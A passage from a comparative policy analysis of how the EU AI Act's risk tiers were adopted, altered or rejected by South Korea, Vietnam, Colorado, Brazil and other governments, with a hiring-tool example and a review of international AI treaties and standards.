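| Tiers | Four: prohibited, high-risk, transparency duties, minimal risk | No ladder; duties for "high-impact" AI and for generative AI | Three: high, medium and low risk |
| Bans | Ten practices | None | A list of prohibited acts, separate from the tiers |
| High-risk uses | Products under Annex I and uses in eight areas under Annex III | Ten areas, plus any added by presidential decree | 46 systems in six sectors |
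| Who classifies | The provider | The provider, who may ask the ministry to confirm | The provider, who must notify the ministry of a high or medium result |
| Check before sale | Conformity assessment, by the provider or an outside body | The provider's own review of whether the AI is high-impact | Conformity assessment, with outside certification for six of the 46 systems |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Left to a government decree |
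| Start of the high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | 22 January 2026, with a one-year grace period | List in force since 15 August 2026; first deadline 1 March 2027 |

### South Korea's "high-impact" AI

Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Framework Act on 26 December 2024. A committee had merged 19 bills into one and changed the term "high-risk AI" to "high-impact AI". Park traces the new term, the best known in the law, to a Canadian bill that later lapsed rather than to the EU.

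Under Korea's law, a system is high-impact if it could significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and operates in one of the listed areas. These are energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, school assessment, decisions by public bodies that affect the public, and judgements that significantly affect a person's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments". Most of this list resembles the EU's Annexes I and III, although Korea has no separate entry for migration, courts or elections.

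Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a company decides whether its own system qualifies as high-impact AI. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, explains how the Ministry of Science and ICT's draft guideline applied the definition. A company first checks whether its system operates in a listed area. It then weighs how essential the affected rights are and how far the system raises the risk to them, and it may also consider the system's benefits and social acceptability. Korean companies do much of this weighing case by case, whereas the EU's legislators did most of it when they wrote Annex III.

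A company that provides high-impact AI must manage the AI's risks, explain its results as far as technology allows, protect users, assign people to oversee it and keep records. The company must also tell users in advance that the product uses such AI. It need only "endeavor" to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and it faces no penalty if it does not. The ministry says it based the detailed duties on the EU's Act as well as a Korean standards body's guideline and an American risk management framework.

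FPF's *Comparative table* of the EU, Korean and Japanese laws notes that the Korean Act bans no uses of AI, although Korean campaign groups had pressed for EU-style bans. The final law also omits the principle of "allow first, regulate later", which the ministry had wanted it to declare and the National Human Rights Commission had opposed.

The maximum fine is well under a thousandth of the EU's fixed sum of €35 million, so a big company probably has more to fear from the ministry's power to order it to correct or suspend a service. During the grace period the ministry issues no fines and investigates only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses.

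Before the Act took effect, the ministry narrowed it through a decree and guidelines. The January 2026 guideline covers hiring only when it is fully automated, and treats electricity, drinking water and some public services the same way. Makers of digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships can skip some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws for their own sectors. The statute's list resembles Annex III, but the ministry acknowledged that few systems currently qualify as high-impact, apart from cars that can drive without human supervision.

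Korea had no single market to harmonise and no prospect of an adequacy decision to encourage it to follow the EU. Park attributes the choice mainly to the ministry, part of which began as a telecommunications regulator. In Park's account, the ministry wanted authority over a new technology and a law as quickly as possible, and accepted some regulation to win over campaigners and progressive lawmakers. Park was a participant who advised the ministry against the EU model in 2021 and belongs to the presidential AI council, which has since told the ministry to prepare amendments. But the account explains why Korea adopted the EU's general structure and then worked to limit its effects.

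Criticism also came from abroad, where ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) called for narrower definitions and objected to the law's "blunt regulatory triggers". The National Assembly amended the Act on 31 December 2025, three weeks before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the changes included a larger national AI committee and a definition of training data.

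Korea's high-impact duties began more than six months before the EU's Annex III duties were originally due to start. The Omnibus postponed the EU duties, which widened the gap to over 22 months. Korea therefore has no European experience to draw on. The ministry states in its guideline on impact assessments that it will revise the guideline once the EU issues its own template. Park asks why, in that case, Korea was in such a hurry.

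### Vietnam's three levels

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that much of it comes from the EU's Act. An earlier draft was even closer to the Act, with four levels of risk, the highest being "unacceptable", according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's Draft AI Law* describes a fine linked to revenue, also like the EU's. Legislators dropped both before the final vote.

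The enacted law has three levels:

- High-risk systems can cause significant harm to life, health, legitimate rights, national or public interests, or national security.
- Medium-risk systems can confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI or with content it has generated.
- Low-risk systems are all the others.

Vietnam's medium-risk level roughly matches the EU's transparency duties. Its high-risk level covers more kinds of harm than the EU's, which concerns health, safety and fundamental rights. A system could be high-risk in Vietnam because it threatens the state's interests, even if it harms no particular person.

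Article 7 of the Vietnamese law lists prohibited acts. Two resemble practices that the EU bans: using faked people or events to manipulate others systematically and cause serious harm, and exploiting vulnerable groups such as children or disabled people. Most of the other prohibitions cover using AI for something already illegal, disabling human oversight, or hiding information that the law requires people to disclose. The article also bans fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order. It does not mention social scoring or emotion recognition.

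A decree in force since 1 May 2026 explains how a provider assigns a level, as Nam Dương, in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, sets out. In practice the provider works through these steps:

1. It compares the system with a list issued by the Prime Minister. Only a system on the list is high-risk. The provider classifies complete systems and does not have to classify a model on its own.
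2. If the system is not listed, the provider asks whether people could fail to recognise the system, or its output, as AI. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* notes exceptions for purely technical editing and for systems that do not deal with the public or supply content to it. If the answer is yes and no exception applies, the system is medium-risk.
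3. Any other system is low-risk, and the provider need not notify anyone.
4. For a high- or medium-risk system, the provider prepares a file on its purpose, users, data and safeguards, and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal before anyone uses it. The portal is meant to issue an identification code automatically, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026).
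5. A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment. VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026) adds that the provider must repeat it after an incident or a significant change in the system's functions or data.

The provider is legally responsible for assigning the correct risk level. If an organisation using the system changes it in a way that creates new or higher risks, that organisation and the provider must reclassify it together.

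The Vietnamese Prime Minister's list of high-risk AI systems has been in force since 15 August 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 31 systems in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in court proceedings. Of the transport systems, 25 concern aviation, which the EU leaves largely to its aviation laws. Each entry has conditions, and most entries cover a system only if it acts without a person's approval. For example, AI that assigns aircraft to boarding gates is high-risk if airport staff do not approve its choices.

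Much of this is not yet in operation. As of June 2026, the ministry had not launched the portal, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. No listed system has reached its compliance deadline yet. Companies that were already running listed systems have until 1 March 2027, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Companies that launch one within six months of the list taking effect also have until 1 March 2027.

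Baker McKenzie points out that the law also leaves fines to the government, which must issue a decree before anyone can enforce them. index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND* describes a draft decree for the digital technology industry that would cap fines for organisations at 200 million dong, or less than $8,000. It is unclear whether that decree would cover the AI law.

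Vietnam is stricter than the EU in one respect. Unlike the AI Act, its law normally requires an organisation using a high-risk system to compensate victims for damage the system causes, even if everyone followed the rules. The organisation can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer.

### One hiring tool under three laws

The CV-ranking tool classified earlier under the EU's rules shows how far the three laws differ. Suppose the vendor offers it in three versions.

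| Version | EU | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks CVs for a recruiter, who decides | High-risk | Not high-impact | Low risk |
| Rejects applicants without human involvement | High-risk | High-impact | Not high-risk; low risk unless it deals with applicants directly |
| Interviews applicants through a chatbot, then ranks them for a recruiter | High-risk, with transparency duties | Not high-impact, but the generative AI duties apply | Probably medium risk |

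In the EU, all three versions of the hiring tool are high-risk, whether or not a recruiter makes the final decision. Korea's statute names employment, but under the ministry's guideline a tool is not high-impact if a recruiter makes the real decision. Vietnam's list contains no hiring tools, and the danger of unfair rejection does not affect the tool's risk level there. The ordinary version is low-risk because it does not deal with the public. Adding a chatbot probably raises it to medium risk, but only because applicants might think they are talking to a person.

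Vietnam treats credit much as Korea treats hiring. A bank's AI is high-risk if it makes the final decision on a loan above a set size without a credit officer's approval. The EU's list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness even if a bank employee makes the final decision. One reason for the EU's approach is that a recruiter or loan officer with hundreds of files may simply accept the computer's ranking. The Korean and Vietnamese approach is easier to apply and spares many ordinary products, but a company might escape the duties by having an employee click "approve".

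The laws also differ over whom the vendor must protect. Park follows a tool from its developer, through a reseller, to a company that uses it to assess a job applicant. Under the EU's Act, the developer and the hiring company both have duties that protect the applicant. Korea's ministry treats the hiring company as a "user", so the developer and the reseller must protect the company, which could have protected itself in its contract with them. As a user, the company has no high-impact duties towards the applicant.

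Park considers this a serious mistake and compares AI rules to environmental laws, which protect everyone a product might harm, not just its buyers. Park also thinks the statute's term "AI use business operator" more naturally means the company that uses the tool. The guidelines are also inconsistent, since elsewhere they advise companies to consider the people affected. Korean judges may eventually agree with Park, because the guidelines do not bind them.

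The Vietnamese law defines an "affected person" separately from a user and requires providers and users of high-risk systems to give affected people information about those systems. Hiring tools are not on the high-risk list, so the requirement does not cover job applicants screened by these tools.

### Kazakhstan, Peru and El Salvador

Kazakhstan's president signed the country's AI law in November 2025. The law sorts systems into minimal, medium and high risk, levels similar to Vietnam's. Its bans are much closer to the EU's and cover social scoring, manipulation and, with exceptions, live biometric identification in public places.

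Peru passed a short law to promote AI in July 2023, before the EU had finished its AI Act. The risk categories are in a regulation of 9 September 2025, which, as Park notes, took effect on the same day as Korea's Act. The regulation forbids improper uses and separately lists high-risk ones, which include choosing and dismissing workers. Peru's treatment of the CV ranker is therefore probably closer to the EU's than Korea's or Vietnam's is.

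El Salvador's 2025 law for the promotion of AI creates a national AI agency and encourages investment. It has more in common with Japan's AI law, which FPF describes as having no risk levels, bans or fines, than with the EU's, so it is weak evidence that the EU's tiers are spreading.

### Countries that have to adopt the Act

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area, which extends most of the EU's single market to them. In return, they adopt the EU laws that govern that market, including the AI Act. Norway's government consulted in 2025 on a national law to implement the Act. EU candidates such as Albania and Serbia must also adopt it, but have some choice about when.

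These countries will have the EU's exact lists and will normally have to adopt later changes, such as the Omnibus, so their laws will match the EU's more closely than any voluntary copy. But they are adopting the tiers because of treaties and membership talks, so their laws are little evidence of whether the tiers appeal to a government that is free to reject them.

Switzerland is a better test of that, because it trades heavily with the EU but belongs to neither the EU nor the European Economic Area. In February 2025 its government decided that any legal changes should be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in key areas of fundamental rights, such as data protection.

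### Shared words, lists or duties

When people say that a country has copied the AI Act, they may mean its wording, its lists of AI uses or the duties it imposes. A country may adopt one of these without the others.

Wording is the easiest part of the EU's law to borrow and the weakest evidence of its influence. Vietnam's law uses "provider", "deployer", "high-risk" and "conformity assessment" much as the EU does. Its definition of an AI system is nearly the same as the EU's, and Korea's is similar. But the EU based its definition on the OECD's, so the similarity may come from a common source. A law can also follow the EU's content while using different terms. Korea replaced "high-risk" with a Canadian term but kept much of the EU's list of high-risk uses.

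A country's list of high-risk uses matters most in determining which AI it counts as dangerous. The list in Korea's statute is fairly close to the EU's Annex III, but the ministry's guideline removes most of the overlap. Vietnam's list shares a few entries with the EU's, such as exam marking and credit, but elsewhere Vietnam and the EU differ on how serious a danger is. The EU bans emotion recognition in schools except for medical or safety reasons, while Vietnam classes a system that monitors pupils' emotions as high-risk and lets its provider carry out the conformity assessment. The EU also bans the use of biometric data to deduce a person's race or religion, but Vietnam permits AI that classifies people by ethnicity or religion as a basis for administrative measures, as long as an outside body certifies it.

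The EU's duties for high-risk systems have spread more successfully, at least to Vietnam, as Siegmann and Anderljung thought they might. Vietnam requires providers of these systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical files and logs, allow for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment, as the EU does. Crum's prediction that governments would copy the EU's bans fits Kazakhstan and Peru, fits Vietnam only slightly, and does not fit Korea.

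Shared duties save a company some work even where the lists differ. A vendor with a technical file for an EU exam-marking system could reuse much of it in Vietnam, where the decree accepts equivalent international documentation. But the vendor could not carry over the EU risk tier. Its CV ranker, which needs the heaviest paperwork in Europe, would need almost none in Vietnam.

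## Where laws with risk tiers stalled, were repealed or were refused

Colorado was the first US state to pass a general AI law, and it is the only American entry on Park's list of governments with risk tiers. It repealed that law on 14 May 2026, nearly seven weeks before the duties were due to begin. Brazil's Senate approved a bill with tiers in December 2024, but it has stalled in the lower house. Canada's bill lapsed, and the UK and Japan, among others, decided against such a law.

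### Colorado gives up its "high-risk" tier

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, followed the EU's graded model but defined risk more narrowly, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law classed a system as "high-risk" if it was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision about a person, such as whether to offer a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It had no tier of banned systems. Legislators were worried about algorithmic discrimination, in which a system disadvantages people because of their race, sex or another protected trait.

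When Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and called for amendments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A year later, legislators had changed nothing. Polis, the state's attorney general Phil Weiser, a US senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver, all Democrats, then asked them to delay the law until January 2027, according to xAI's court complaint (2026). Legislators agreed only to move the start from February to June 2026.

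xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed that complaint on 9 April 2026 to block the law. On 24 April the US Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department objected that companies would have to prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while the law exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

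A CV ranker that never sees applicants' race can still reject more black applicants than white ones because it gives weight to their postcodes. Colorado wanted developers to guard against this. The US Department of Justice argued that the state's AI Act would compel developers to discriminate by race or sex themselves, in breach of the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

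No court ruled on that argument before the repeal. On 27 April the judge paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Weiser, the official xAI was suing. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. The state Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | 2024 law, repealed | Replacement, from 1 January 2027 |
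|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "High-risk" AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Automated technology that "materially influences" such a decision |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | None stated |
| Risk management programme | Required of companies using the system | None |
| Impact assessment | Required of companies using the system | None |
| Discrimination that a company discovers | Developer must report it to the attorney general | No duty to report |
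| Technical documentation | From developer to user company | From developer to user company, with notice of important changes |
| After a decision against someone | Notice and a way to challenge it | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

Law firms disagree about whether Colorado's replacement law is broader or narrower than the original. Davis Wright Tremaine calls its scope "significantly narrower", but Goodwin thinks it may apply to more decisions, because a system now only has to be more than a trivial factor in a decision and banks have lost their exemption. Goodwin's reading fits the definitions better. The new law seems to cover more decisions but require much less of companies for each one.

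The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives ranking as an example of material influence, so Colorado's law still covers a tool that ranks CVs, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Colorado's treatment of the tool is therefore closer to the EU's than to Korea's or Vietnam's. A rejected applicant can ask for a review by someone who has the power to overrule the software and does not simply defer to it. But nobody has to assess the tool's risks before using it, and the law no longer calls it "high-risk".

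Colorado replaced its European-style duties but kept a list of sensitive decisions that overlaps with Annex III, including those on education, jobs, lending, insurance and public benefits. Like Annex III, the list leaves out fraud detection. Goodwin compares the new consumer rights with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American law of 1970, so the replacement has a domestic model. It divides liability for discrimination between the developer and the company using the system according to fault, and neither can use a contract to pass its share to the other. Some companies may keep testing their systems even without the old duties. Vietnam did almost the reverse of Colorado, borrowing the EU's duties but applying them to quite different uses.

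The dispute may also continue after the law's repeal. The judge's April order covers any replacement law, which Weiser cannot enforce until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's next request for an injunction. In July the Trump administration was still citing the repealed law in a proposal aimed at state AI rules, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

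### Brazil's bill waits in the Chamber

Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, is much closer to the AI Act than either Colorado law. It forbids uses in an "excessive" tier, imposes heavy duties on those in a "high" tier and applies lighter rules to everything else. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, set out the lists that a Senate committee approved on 5 December 2024. They write for Data Privacy Brasil, which helped draft the original text and wanted the bill to pass.

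| Use of AI | EU | Brazilian committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned | Banned for public authorities |
| Live biometric identification in public places | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned, with exceptions |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Banned since 2 December 2026 | Banned |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which does not cover military AI | Banned |
| Emotion recognition at work and in schools | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | High-risk |
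| Selecting job applicants | High-risk | High-risk |
| Self-driving vehicles | Mostly left to vehicle law | High-risk if they significantly endanger people |

Brazilian senators borrowed from the EU's AI Act but also added bans of their own. They wrote a ban on systems for producing child sexual abuse material two years before the EU's ban began to apply, and their ban on autonomous weapons cannot have come from the AI Act.

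Anyone who puts a high-risk system on the Brazilian market would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights and publish the conclusions. People affected could demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. Companies could choose to assess their systems' risk level in advance. Brazil would rely on its existing regulators, with the data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinating them. Senators had dropped an earlier plan for one central authority.

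The bill lost several provisions on its way through the Senate:

- Rules on mass layoffs, and workers' right to take part in impact assessments. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed them after requests from the National Confederation of Industry.
- Threats to democracy and to the integrity of information as grounds for adding new high-risk uses.
- A duty on developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling it.

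The last of these cuts matters most for frontier systems, because the duty would have applied to a developer before anyone had chosen a use for the model. The high-risk list survived largely intact, as did regulators' power to add to it. The bill also kept a section requiring AI companies to pay for the copyrighted works they train on. The EU's risk tiers don't cover such payments, so a deputy may oppose the bill without objecting to its risk categories.

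Brazil's full Senate approved the AI bill unanimously on 10 December 2024, according to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a review by the law firm TozziniFreire. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, and the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, agreed that Ribeiro would present a final report on 19 May 2026 and that deputies would vote on 27 May, but neither happened. TozziniFreire blames political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the approaching elections.

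On 9 June Motta said the text was still being written and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Those talks matter because the Senate has the final say on any changes the Chamber makes. By July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

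On 23 November, after the elections, the columnist Leitão (2026) wrote in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* that the bill was still stuck. Leitão blames a group of deputies allied with the technology companies and says their strategy is to postpone the vote as long as possible, then strip the bill of substance and leave the difficult questions to later regulations. If they succeed, Brazil could adopt the names of the EU's tiers without a settled list of what belongs in them.

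Meanwhile, Brazil's sector regulators have begun regulating AI on their own. Since August 2026 the Federal Council of Medicine has required doctors to keep the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, and has barred AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients. The telecoms regulator has added eight principles for AI to its rules. Although Brazil's Senate voted for a bill with risk tiers, the country is coming to resemble Britain, which chose to regulate AI by sector.

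### Canada and Chile

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have regulated "high-impact systems", but at first it left their definition to later regulations. In 2023 ministers proposed a list of seven classes, including systems used in hiring, healthcare and policing. The bill died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and ended the parliamentary session. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, wanted to put less emphasis on regulation and more on getting businesses to use AI.

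Chile's government proposed a bill in May 2024 with four levels of risk, from unacceptable to no evident risk. The lower house passed it in 2025 and sent it to the Senate, but it was still pending when Park made the list in early 2026. Greenleaf also used Chile as the example of a country that writes EU law into its own, although the example relies on this unenacted bill.

### Governments that chose another way

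Japan and India both put the spread of AI first. Japan's law of May 2025 promotes research and use, partly because the government thinks the country has fallen behind in both. Officials can investigate abuses and advise companies. In guidelines published in November 2025, India's government rejected a separate AI law for now, arguing that existing laws on subjects such as data protection and online content could deal with most harms. It recommended a risk framework based on evidence of harm in India, which would classify AI according to Indian conditions instead of starting from Annex III.

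In 2023 Britain asked its existing regulators to apply five general principles, such as fairness and safety, to AI in their own fields. The government of the time feared that a rigid law would hold back innovation and soon go out of date. Labour won the 2024 election with a promise of binding rules, but these were to cover the few companies developing the most powerful models rather than the uses on the EU's list.

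Switzerland's sector-specific approach is a compromise. According to CEPA, Swiss officials want to stay compatible with the EU to protect Swiss companies, without imposing EU-style requirements at home. A Swiss company can still comply with the AI Act for its European customers, whatever Swiss law requires.

Taiwan is harder to place. In December 2025 its legislature passed a basic law on AI that sets out principles and asks the digital ministry to develop a risk classification in line with international practice. The law lists no high-risk uses and sets no fines. Officials may eventually borrow from Annex III, but they could equally use an American framework or an international standard.

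China regulates AI mainly by the type of service. It introduced separate rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic media in January 2023 and generative AI offered to the public in August 2023. Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. A chatbot can therefore face more scrutiny in China than software that ranks CVs and is sold only to employers, whereas the EU regulates the CV software more strictly.

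China also has a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025. It recommends grading risk by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. Only the first criterion resembles Annex III. The revised framework also covers the loss of human control over AI, which is not on the EU's high-risk list.

### Five explanations

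**US federal pressure.** In Colorado, which looks like the clearest case, Washington probably strengthened a campaign that the state's own Democrats had begun. The Justice Department joined the lawsuit against the law three weeks before the repeal. The lawsuit can't have started the rewrite, because Polis had already released draft language in March that divided liability much as the final law does, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Federal pressure did begin before March, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. But Polis had criticised the law a year and a half before that order, and he also supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

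Similar pressure has so far failed to stop Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which took effect on 1 August 2026 with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued there too, and the Justice Department again supported the company (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed, and the ruling did not settle whether the ban violates free speech. Minnesota's law, which targets one specific harm, remained in force, while Colorado's broader law did not. Goodwin finds that the federal campaign has not slowed the rate at which states pass AI laws.

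There is less evidence of American pressure on foreign AI laws. Leitão reports that 20 Republican members of Congress asked the White House to make a Brazilian technology bill a priority in trade talks, but they seem to have meant a competition bill that was also before the Chamber. Trump's threat of 100% tariffs targeted countries that tax American digital services. South Korea and Vietnam, which depend heavily on exports to the US, both brought their AI laws into force in 2026.

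**Compliance cost.** Colorado's changes fit this explanation well, because the risk programmes and impact assessments it removed were among the law's most laborious requirements. In Brazil, Gomes changed provisions that raised costs for business and directed the governance duties at high-risk systems, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça*. The bill still stalled. Vietnam is a counterexample, since it adopted the EU's costly conformity assessments even though its companies are on average much poorer than Europe's.

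CEPA argues that start-ups must pay auditors before they can launch a product under the EU's rules. This exaggerates the cost, because providers of most Annex III systems assess their own products. The expected cost may have deterred governments from adopting risk tiers, even though few companies would have to pay it.

The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, whom CEPA cites, argues that the AI Act combines product-safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law. The resulting "patchwork" is hard for lawyers in Europe to interpret and harder for a foreign government to copy. Colorado's law, which Polis criticized in similar terms, was much simpler. It had none of the EU's product-safety rules and dealt with only one kind of harm. Kazakhstan and Vietnam dealt with the complexity by taking only the parts they wanted. Pagallo's argument therefore better explains why no country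 voluntarily copied the whole Act than why some refused tiers altogether.

**Competition for investment.** The cases of Japan and India support this explanation most directly. *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* adds that many countries now want successful AI companies of their own and language models trained on their own languages, so they are wary of rules that might burden local developers. They had less reason to worry about this with GDPR because most of the companies they wanted to regulate were American.

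But a government can try to attract investors and still have risk tiers. South Korea's law comes with tax breaks and research funds, according to CEPA. In Brazil, Ribeiro asked Congress in June 2026 to prioritise incentives for data centres but refused to put them in the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). He evidently saw the two as compatible, although he wanted the incentives to come first.

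**The EU's own delay.** Goodwin lists the EU's May 2026 agreement to postpone its high-risk duties among the concerns that led Colorado to reconsider. That agreement can't have been the original cause, because Polis's draft was already two months old. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for a delay may have made Colorado's retreat easier to defend. Canada's bill had died before that proposal, and Britain, Japan and Switzerland had already made their choices. Vietnam was following the EU, and its list of high-risk systems still took effect in August 2026, less than three weeks after the Omnibus.

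Ordinary politics explains some of the remaining cases. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended and Brazil's was not passed before an election, but neither legislature has voted against risk tiers. Brazil's AI bill has now been in the Chamber of Deputies for two years. Its opponents are better organised than those of Brazil's version of GDPR were in 2018, and there is no prospect of an EU adequacy decision to give deputies a reason to act quickly.

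### Few copies, from unexpected places

After Trump returned to the White House, CEPA concluded that the AI Act "finds few takers". It singled out Peru, whose laws it thought lacked effective oversight, and named only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks, although Canada's bill had already died.

CEPA's judgement has held up fairly well on how many countries would copy the Act, but badly on which ones. Without Colorado, the voluntary adopters are South Korea, Vietnam, Peru and Kazakhstan, which together have about as many people as Brazil. Canada and Brazil still have no law, while Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which CEPA did not mention, passed theirs within weeks of each other at the end of 2025. CEPA also suggested that a single notorious AI failure could lead governments to look for a ready-made law. They would now have several versions of the tiers to choose from, and Korea's and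 Vietnam's are both shorter and easier to enforce than the EU's.

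## Treaties and technical standards as a route for the categories

No major international agreement on AI contains the EU's risk tiers. Most ask governments or developers to take more care with riskier uses, and let them decide which uses those are. Technical standards come closer to spreading the EU's categories abroad, because a European standard written for the AI Act can become a national standard in Britain or Turkey without a vote in either parliament.

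| Instrument | Who has accepted it | Is it binding? | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Not yet in force | A general duty to scale measures to risk |
| OECD AI principles | 38 members and eight other countries | No | Advice on managing risk, and a definition of AI that the EU shares |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments and companies that volunteer | No | Advice on managing risk, for developers of advanced AI |
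| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that chooses it | Only through a contract | No tiers; each organisation assesses its own risks |
| European standards for the AI Act | Standards bodies in 34 countries | No, but following them has legal benefits in the EU | The duties of the high-risk tier |

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU signed in September 2024, has no equivalent of the AI Act's Annex III and no list of banned uses. It requires governments to take measures that reflect the severity and likelihood of harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They must also consider whether to ban uses that they find incompatible with human rights. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, therefore exaggerated when she wrote, in a comment on the signing reported by Eunews, that "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes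 global".

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) compared a December 2023 draft of the convention with the AI Act and found that the two consider risk at different stages. The Act uses risk categories to determine which rules apply, whereas the draft applied principles such as equality, privacy and transparency to all AI within the convention's scope before risk was assessed. Those principles covered even fraud-detection software, which Annex III leaves out, if it could interfere with someone's rights.

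The EU had wanted a treaty closer to its own law. In November 2022 its governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for them. According to Almada and Radu, its draft instructions were to seek a risk-based approach fully compatible with the AI Act, with an important role for standards and certification. The final treaty is compatible with the AI Act's risk tiers but doesn't include them.

The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention after Albania signed on 15 June. On 23 October, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still listed 21, and only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members,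 and takes effect at least three months later. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. Even if four more governments ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force before April 2027.

The list of signatories is also poor evidence for von der Leyen's claim. Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Switzerland and the US have signed, but none has a national law with risk tiers. South Korea, Vietnam, Peru and Kazakhstan have such laws but haven't signed, although Peru observed the negotiations.

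### A shared definition of AI

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes the OECD's 2019 principles as the first intergovernmental document on AI and the basis for the G20's principles. The OECD principles commit governments politically but not legally. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI has wider support, from 193 countries, but is also voluntary.

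The OECD principles, one of Greenleaf's examples of this route, are unlikely to spread the EU's risk tiers, because the OECD adopted the principles two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The EU followed the OECD's definition of AI, and legislators dropped a list of techniques from the Commission's proposal to do so. The shared definition helps a company decide whether its product is AI, but not whether it is dangerous, since a CV ranker and a spam filter both meet the definition.

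In October 2023, the G7's Hiroshima process produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. Under both, developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. A developer can follow the code without checking whether any of its products is on the EU's high-risk list. In this respect, the code is more like the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models than like its four risk tiers.

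### How a European standard gets its legal force

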